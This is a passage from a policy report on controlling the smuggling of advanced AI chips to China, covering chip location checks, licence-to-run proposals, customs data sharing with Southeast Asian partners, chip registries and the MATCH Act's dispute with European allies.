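Nvidia has denied Chinese regulators' suspicion that location features could be back doors, and it has publicly opposed "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Supporters of the act say it rules out kill switches, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, says the act "explicitly forbids" them. But the clause it quotes provides only that nobody may read the act as requiring a mechanism, such as a kill switch, that hinders a chip's functions. That wording would still allow a chip maker to add one.

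The simplest ping needs no access to a customer's data. The chip receives a number and returns a signature, and the sender learns which chip replied and roughly how far away it is. Buyers might still suspect that the software does more than this, since it came from an American company under an American law. They could check what it does if Nvidia published the code and let independent experts examine it.

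Fleet Intelligence raises more serious privacy questions than a ping does. Power readings can show how busy a data center is and when it starts a large job, which its competitors would like to know. BIS does not need this information to establish that a chip is in Malaysia. Commerce could limit the required report to the chip's identity and the reply time, and let customers decide whether to share the rest.

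The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could compromise the systems that the chips power, including those of allied countries. Attackers can target any software that accepts messages from outside. Security specialists told TRT World that engineers can build location checks without weakening the chip or exposing customers' secrets. The risk depends on how much the software does. A program that only signs numbers is easier to secure than one that manages a fleet of servers, and data centers already run many fleet-management programs.

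A smuggler with a diverted chip could also attack the location check itself. The most damaging attack would be to extract the chip's secret key, because a computer in Malaysia could then sign replies as if it were the chip. Each chip has its own key, so stealing one would not expose the others' keys unless the thief found a flaw shared by a whole generation of chips. IAPS judges the delay method harder to fake than GPS, though less precise. Under the March text, companies would have to report evidence of tampering, but many smugglers would simply keep the chip offline instead of tampering with it.

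The commercial objection is that foreign customers may turn to other suppliers if American chips come with American monitoring. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in US technology. But many of those customers would otherwise face an export license requirement or an inspection, and a neocloud in Johor might prefer an automatic check to a visit from an American officer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the act would help sales, because the United States can ship chips more freely if it is confident where they go. BIS could put that argument into practice by offering faster licenses to buyers whose chips reliably respond to location checks, though the March text, as Rehman describes it, contains no such reward.

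### Chips that need a license to run

Under the Chip Security Act, BIS could learn that a server had gone missing, but the server would keep working in China. When Foster first described his plans in 2025, they included rules to stop chips from booting without a proper license, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act has no such rules. In November 2026 Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill the following year that would require each advanced processor to verify its license before connecting, Infobae reports.

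He has not yet introduced that bill, but the general idea is that a licensing body issues a signed digital license file for each chip, with the chip's identity and an expiry date. The chip checks the signature when it starts and at intervals afterward, and stops working when the license expires. To renew the license, the owner has to pass a location check or an inspection.

If chips needed renewable licenses to run, a smuggler would gain nothing by keeping them offline, because an offline chip would stop working when its license expired. Licenses could also help with rented computing, which location checks cannot address, if the licensing body refused to renew them for operators that rented to barred customers.

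A shorter license would limit how long smuggled chips could run, but it would make lawful users more vulnerable to an outage of the licensing system. With a 30-day license, a server that leaves for Shenzhen the day after renewal could run for another 29 days. With a six-month license, about 640 smuggled H100s could supply as much chip time before it expired as DeepSeek used for the final training run of its V3 model. But if the licensing system were down for more than a month, every chip with a 30-day license would stop, including those in hospitals and banks that had followed the rules.

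The body that signs the licenses would also hold a great deal of power. An attacker who stole its signing key could unlock smuggled chips, and one who broke into its systems might be able to block renewals for an entire country. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, asks whether the rest of the world can accept the risks of chips that Washington can track and shut down. Foreign governments also have reason to worry that Washington would use this power deliberately. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce, and blocked and then allowed the H20 within a few months. A government that depended on monthly renewals from Washington could expect them to come up in the next trade dispute.

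Two safeguards would reduce these risks but not remove them. Several countries could each hold part of the signing key, so that no country could cut off a buyer alone. Chips could also slow down at first instead of stopping, giving an honest owner time to fix the problem. Both measures would also give a smuggler more time.

Foster would also have to decide whether American owners need licenses. If they do, a fault in the system could stop data centers in Virginia as well as in Malaysia. If they don't, smugglers can buy chips in the United States that run without a license, as Hsu did from a supplier in North Carolina.

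## Sharing export data and enforcement with allies

A location check works only if the chip's owner installs the software. Customs records depend less on the owner's help, because a declared shipment normally leaves a record in both the exporting and the importing country. But a customs service records only the goods that enter or leave its own territory, so officials have to compare their records with a neighbor's to find out that a chip has gone missing abroad.

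### How chips disappear between two countries

In a hypothetical case, an American dealer ships 1,000 H100s to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor declares that it is sending 600 of them on to Malaysia, and Malaysian customs records 200 arriving.

| Customs service | Chips recorded in | Chips recorded out | What its officers would assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1,000 to Singapore | A normal export |
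| Singapore | 1,000 | 600 to Malaysia | 400 are still in Singapore |
| Malaysia | 200 | None | A small import |

None of the three services would notice a problem, and the Malaysian service wouldn't know to expect 600 chips. Only someone with both the Singaporean and Malaysian entries could see that 400 chips were missing.

The comparison can produce false alarms. A shipment may still be in transit when the officials compare their figures. One country may also count servers while the other counts chips, so 600 H100s in one country's records appear as 75 units in the other's. Serial numbers would clear up most of these cases.

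A smuggler who lies consistently is harder to find. The 400 chips recorded as still in Singapore could have been exported as "computer parts", and the records would still match. Comparing records can help inspectors decide where to go first, but they still need to visit.

Customs services would also need to agree on how to describe the goods. They all use the same six-digit product codes, but the codes for processors and computers cover both ordinary and advanced products. A search by code alone would return the 400 H100s mixed in with a huge volume of office equipment.

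In 2025, Singapore was investigating servers that Dell and Super Micro had supplied to local companies, which had then shipped them to Malaysia. The law minister, K Shanmugam, could not say whether the servers had stayed there. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. He had asked Malaysia for records of what happened to the servers after they arrived, and the United States for documents from the suppliers.

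In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that US officials were investigating Apex Logistics, a Singapore-based freight company (not the Alibaba subsidiary with a similar name), over alleged smuggling. According to The Business Times' *Singapore-based Apex Logistics ‘fully cooperating’ in US probe into alleged smuggling*, the suspected route ran from Taiwan to the United States, then to another Asian country, then to Hong Kong, and by road into mainland China. Apex says it handled a small number of such shipments in 2024 and is cooperating. Hong Kong is unlikely to help US investigators, so they would need export records from the last country before it on the route.

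### What records exist

The US government and the chip makers already hold much of the data that a comparison would need, though each set leaves something out:

| Record | Who holds it | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic export filings | US government | Goods leaving the United States | Shipments between foreign countries |
| License applications and licenses | BIS | Sales that need a license | Sales that need none, such as those to most buyers in Japan |
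| Monthly reports under § 743.10 | BIS | Shipments to American-owned buyers in five countries | All other buyers |
| Serial numbers | Chip and server makers | Individual machines | Resales that nobody reports |

License records are fairly detailed. Under the rules in force in August 2026, as reproduced by the US trade regulation website CustomsMobile, an applicant must submit a purchase order for covered AI chips and state their combined TPP. BIS generally limits the license to the quantity on the order. These records will become more useful now that most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a license.

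The § 743.10 reports are the monthly filings that exempt sales to American-owned buyers from the November 2026 license requirement for five countries. According to The National Law Review (2026), each report must give:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the destination and any additional end users;
- the product's name, its stock number and its exact paragraph in the control list;
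- the TPP, the quantity and the date.

If a dealer ships 10,000 H100s to an American cloud company's site in Johor on January 12, 2027, it must report the sale by February 1. Resellers that ship from one foreign country to another must also report, so the reports cover some trade that never appears in US export filings.

But the reports cover only the buyers that BIS trusts most. They also don't have to include serial numbers, so an official who found an H100 in Shenzhen could not trace it to a particular report. BIS could fix this by adding a column for serial numbers, since the manufacturers already number their products.

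### What governments may share

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act requires the government to withhold from the public any information it obtains through license applications, required reports or enforcement work, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing it is in the national interest. A similar rule in the law on trade statistics protects export filings.

These rules mainly restrict public disclosure. They leave room for BIS to give Malaysian customs a shipment record in confidence, and the Secretary can make a national-interest finding if there is any doubt. The statute also protects information that BIS receives under an international agreement, which should reassure a partner that its companies' data won't be released through a US records request.

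Sharing evidence is harder in criminal cases, because what prosecutors present to a grand jury is secret and they generally need a judge's permission to give it to a foreign government. That may be one reason Singapore has received so little help with its inquiries into Super Micro, although the Justice Department hasn't given a reason. When asked about cooperation, the department pointed to its March press release on the Super Micro arrests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*.

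Partners' own laws can limit how much they help. A Singaporean minister told parliament in 2025 that customs officers helped foreign counterparts "to the extent our law permits", as quoted in Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025).

### Malaysia

Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for high-performance American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. It does not require a license to import them, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Officials can therefore count chips that leave with a permit more easily than chips that arrive, but permit records will not include chips that are smuggled out.

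Malaysia's planned data-center disclosure law would help close this gap. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, wants companies that plan to build data centers to disclose the centers' operators, locations, chip imports and electricity use (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). The plan also covers centers that are already running, which account for 55 of the 117 approved projects, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

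Tom's Hardware, quoted by The Vanguard USA, argued that it is "virtually impossible" to tell how many chips a site has from its electricity use. Ten megawatts could power 6,700 B200s or, at 1,050 watts each, about 9,500 H200s, and busy chips use far more power than idle ones. Power figures are more useful for identifying a buyer with far too little capacity for its order, such as the Bangkok company that allegedly ordered $2.5 billion of servers.

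Johari has not said whether operators would have to disclose models and serial numbers. Without those details, Malaysia could tell the United States the number of chips at each site, but nobody could check whether the installed chips were the ones the seller had shipped.

Malaysia's response to the Megaspeed affair shows how much its enforcement depends on information from other governments. On November 10 Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Singapore had asked Malaysia for information in March 2025, but that request concerned the server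 fraud case and may have been informal.

After BIS listed Megaspeed and its affiliates, Malaysia's investment agency said it would advise data centers not to host or serve them, according to The Business Times. Malaysia was helping to enforce a US list that Malaysian law does not require anyone to follow.

### Singapore and Taiwan

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24, 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls," but added that Singapore did not want companies to use the country as a conduit (The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Singapore prosecutes people who lie to its own customs service or to sellers. Its 2025 fraud case against three men grew out of an anonymous tip and raids on 22 locations rather than an American request.

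In November 2026 Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained that it had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States in its inquiry into Megaspeed and other companies. Wong said that Singapore had asked for information and that "not all of it was forthcoming". US officials accuse transit countries of tolerating evasion, and they weaken their case if they don't answer those countries' questions.

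Singapore and the United States are working on a way to share information so that, in Wong's words, "America can do its own enforcement". This is a sensible division of labor, in which Singapore would provide facts about shipments and BIS would decide whether someone had broken American law. Neither government has published details.

Taiwan has gone further in its own law by requiring a permit to export strategic high-tech goods. This requirement exposed the 56 servers that smugglers had declared as bound for Japan. In June 2025 Taiwan also added Huawei and the Chinese chip maker SMIC to its list of foreign companies that exporters need permission to supply. A permit system gives officials a reason to read the paperwork before goods leave, which customs officers in a busy port seldom do.

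### The limits of the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a forum where 42 governments coordinate controls on sensitive goods. Since 1996, its members have agreed on lists of weapons and civilian products with military uses, but the forum was not designed to track chips.

Any change to the Wassenaar lists needs consensus, and Russia is a member, so it can block a control aimed at its own suppliers or at China. Each member also applies the lists through its own laws and makes its own licensing decisions. The United States wrote entry 3A090 by itself, and Wassenaar does not require other members to adopt its thresholds.

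Many of the places that matter for diversion are also outside the group, including China, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and all five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026.

Members exchange some information about exports, but it would not reveal much diversion. As of April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules for the American reports did not require reexports to be reported, so they would not cover the 600 chips that left Singapore for Malaysia in the invented example.

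Even a government with good data may lack the legal power to act on it. The European Union's regulation on dual-use goods has no equivalent of the US Entity List. It lets member states block exports of unlisted products that may serve certain uses, mainly weapons of mass destruction and military purposes in countries under an arms embargo. An official in Rotterdam who learned that a trading company was a front for a Chinese cloud provider would have trouble stopping its order for that reason alone. The EU can sanction companies by name, but only if all 27 member governments agree.

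### Registries, pooled records and a smaller group

Several researchers have proposed a registry that would record who owns each advanced chip. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald recommended one in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 working paper from the Center for a New American Security. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed an international version in 2024 in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would have to report every transfer, and each chip could carry a unique identifier.

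With a registry, the distributor in the invented example would have to name a recipient for each of the 600 chips, and the recipient would have to confirm delivery. Within days, the registry would show the 400 missing chips as unconfirmed, with their serial numbers. Location signals could then be checked against the same list.

A chip registry is practical because few companies make these chips, and registering a chip would cost very little compared with its price. But Sastry and colleagues warned that a registry could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips". Shell companies could also confirm deliveries that never happened, so inspectors would still have to visit a sample of the sites.

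Deciding who runs the registry may be harder than building it. A complete registry would show how much computing power every country and company had, which would make it an obvious target for spies. Partners might not want the United States to hold it, and the United States would probably not accept a body in which China had a seat.

Pooling customs data is a more modest step, and allies have done something similar before. The United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom agreed on a common list of 50 product codes for goods that Russia needs for its weapons, so their officials can look for the same goods in their trade data. These codes are too broad for AI chips, so the allies would have to add product names or serial numbers.

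Governments could start sharing export data without revealing prices or customers. Each customs service would submit only serial numbers, dates and the direction of travel, scrambled with a shared secret key so outsiders couldn't read them. Officials would ask for the names behind a shipment only if the serial numbers did not match. This would address much of the concern about trade secrets, but exporters would have to declare serial numbers, and a smuggler could still leave a shipment out of the records.

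A more ambitious proposal is to form a new group of states that make advanced technology. Kevin Wolf, who ran the licensing side of BIS under President Obama, and Emily Weinstein, then a researcher at Georgetown University, made the case for it in *COCOM's Daughter?* (2022). They argued that the existing groups are too focused on weapons and too large to agree on controls that serve broader strategic aims. The title refers to COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc until 1994.

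For chips, such a group could be very small. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control most of the designs, factories, memory and manufacturing tools, so they could record nearly every advanced chip when it is made. But diversion happens later in the supply chain, in countries outside the group. The group would have to offer Malaysia or Thailand something in exchange for their customs data, such as faster licenses. Taiwan's membership would also be awkward for governments that do not recognize it.

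### Pressure instead of agreement

The November 2026 rule relies more on threats. BIS threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, and temporary export prohibitions against foreigners involved in it. The rule also gives countries a reason to cooperate, since BIS will consider their cooperation when it reviews license applications. BIS could strengthen this incentive by publishing what a country must do to get off the list of five, such as sharing customs data every month.

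The Match Act would put much heavier pressure on allies over chipmaking machines. Lawmakers introduced it in April 2026, and it is one of the three bills in the defense package. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main controls. One would ban the sale of immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with deep ultraviolet light, to anyone in China. The other would restrict equipment, parts and technical support for five named Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC, and all their affiliates.

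US agencies would have 60 days to list the equipment and facilities, and the Commerce Department would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent rules. If the president signed the bill at the end of December, the 150 days would end between late May and late July 2027, depending on when they begin. If talks failed, the United States would apply the foreign direct product rule to the allies' companies. Sales from the Netherlands to China by the Dutch company ASML, the leading maker of these machines, would then be subject to US law.

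Supporters of the MATCH Act want to close a gap in the rules on servicing. American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Servicing now matters more than new sales. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, but without maintenance the output of working chips would decline within 12 to 18 months.

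Negotiators have since softened that part. Eastland reported on December 4 that foreign companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban.

### What partners object to

The Dutch government calls the Match Act's reach into other countries "unacceptable" and says that the Netherlands must decide on its own export controls. The country also has a large financial stake, since China accounted for a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion. The company's finance chief estimated that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or nearly €5 billion at the 2025 level. The licensing version should reduce revenue by less, depending on how many licenses BIS grants.

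Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to a POLITICO report that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua relayed in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that there was no leakage from Europe. He may be right about illegal sales, but the Match Act mostly concerns work that European law allows, so the two sides disagree about what to control as well as enforcement.

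Europeans also point out that Washington licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 to China but wants ASML to give up business there. That complaint is hard to answer, although the AI Overwatch Act would at least stop sales of more powerful chips.

Trade secrets are a bigger worry for data centers. Royce Tan of MBSB Research said that Malaysia's first priority should be a secure, confidential way to report, so that officials can identify affected sites without exposing commercial information, according to The Jakarta Post. American companies have the same interest, because if BIS gave § 743.10 reports to Malaysian officials, it would reveal the expansion plans of every American cloud company there.

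Partners also have reason to doubt that American rules will last. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from partners and industry, and in November 2026 it reversed its earlier advice on rented computing. Malaysia had meanwhile made data centers a national priority. Data-center and cloud projects made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth 123.5 billion ringgit, according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026). A property consultant in Johor told the newspaper that investors had become more selective but had not left.

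A law like the Match Act would at least be more stable, since a president could not reverse it alone. For data sharing, a written agreement would serve partners better than a statute or a threat. It could specify what each government shares, how quickly the others must answer a request (Singapore has been asking for answers since March 2025), and what notice the United States gives before it changes the rules.
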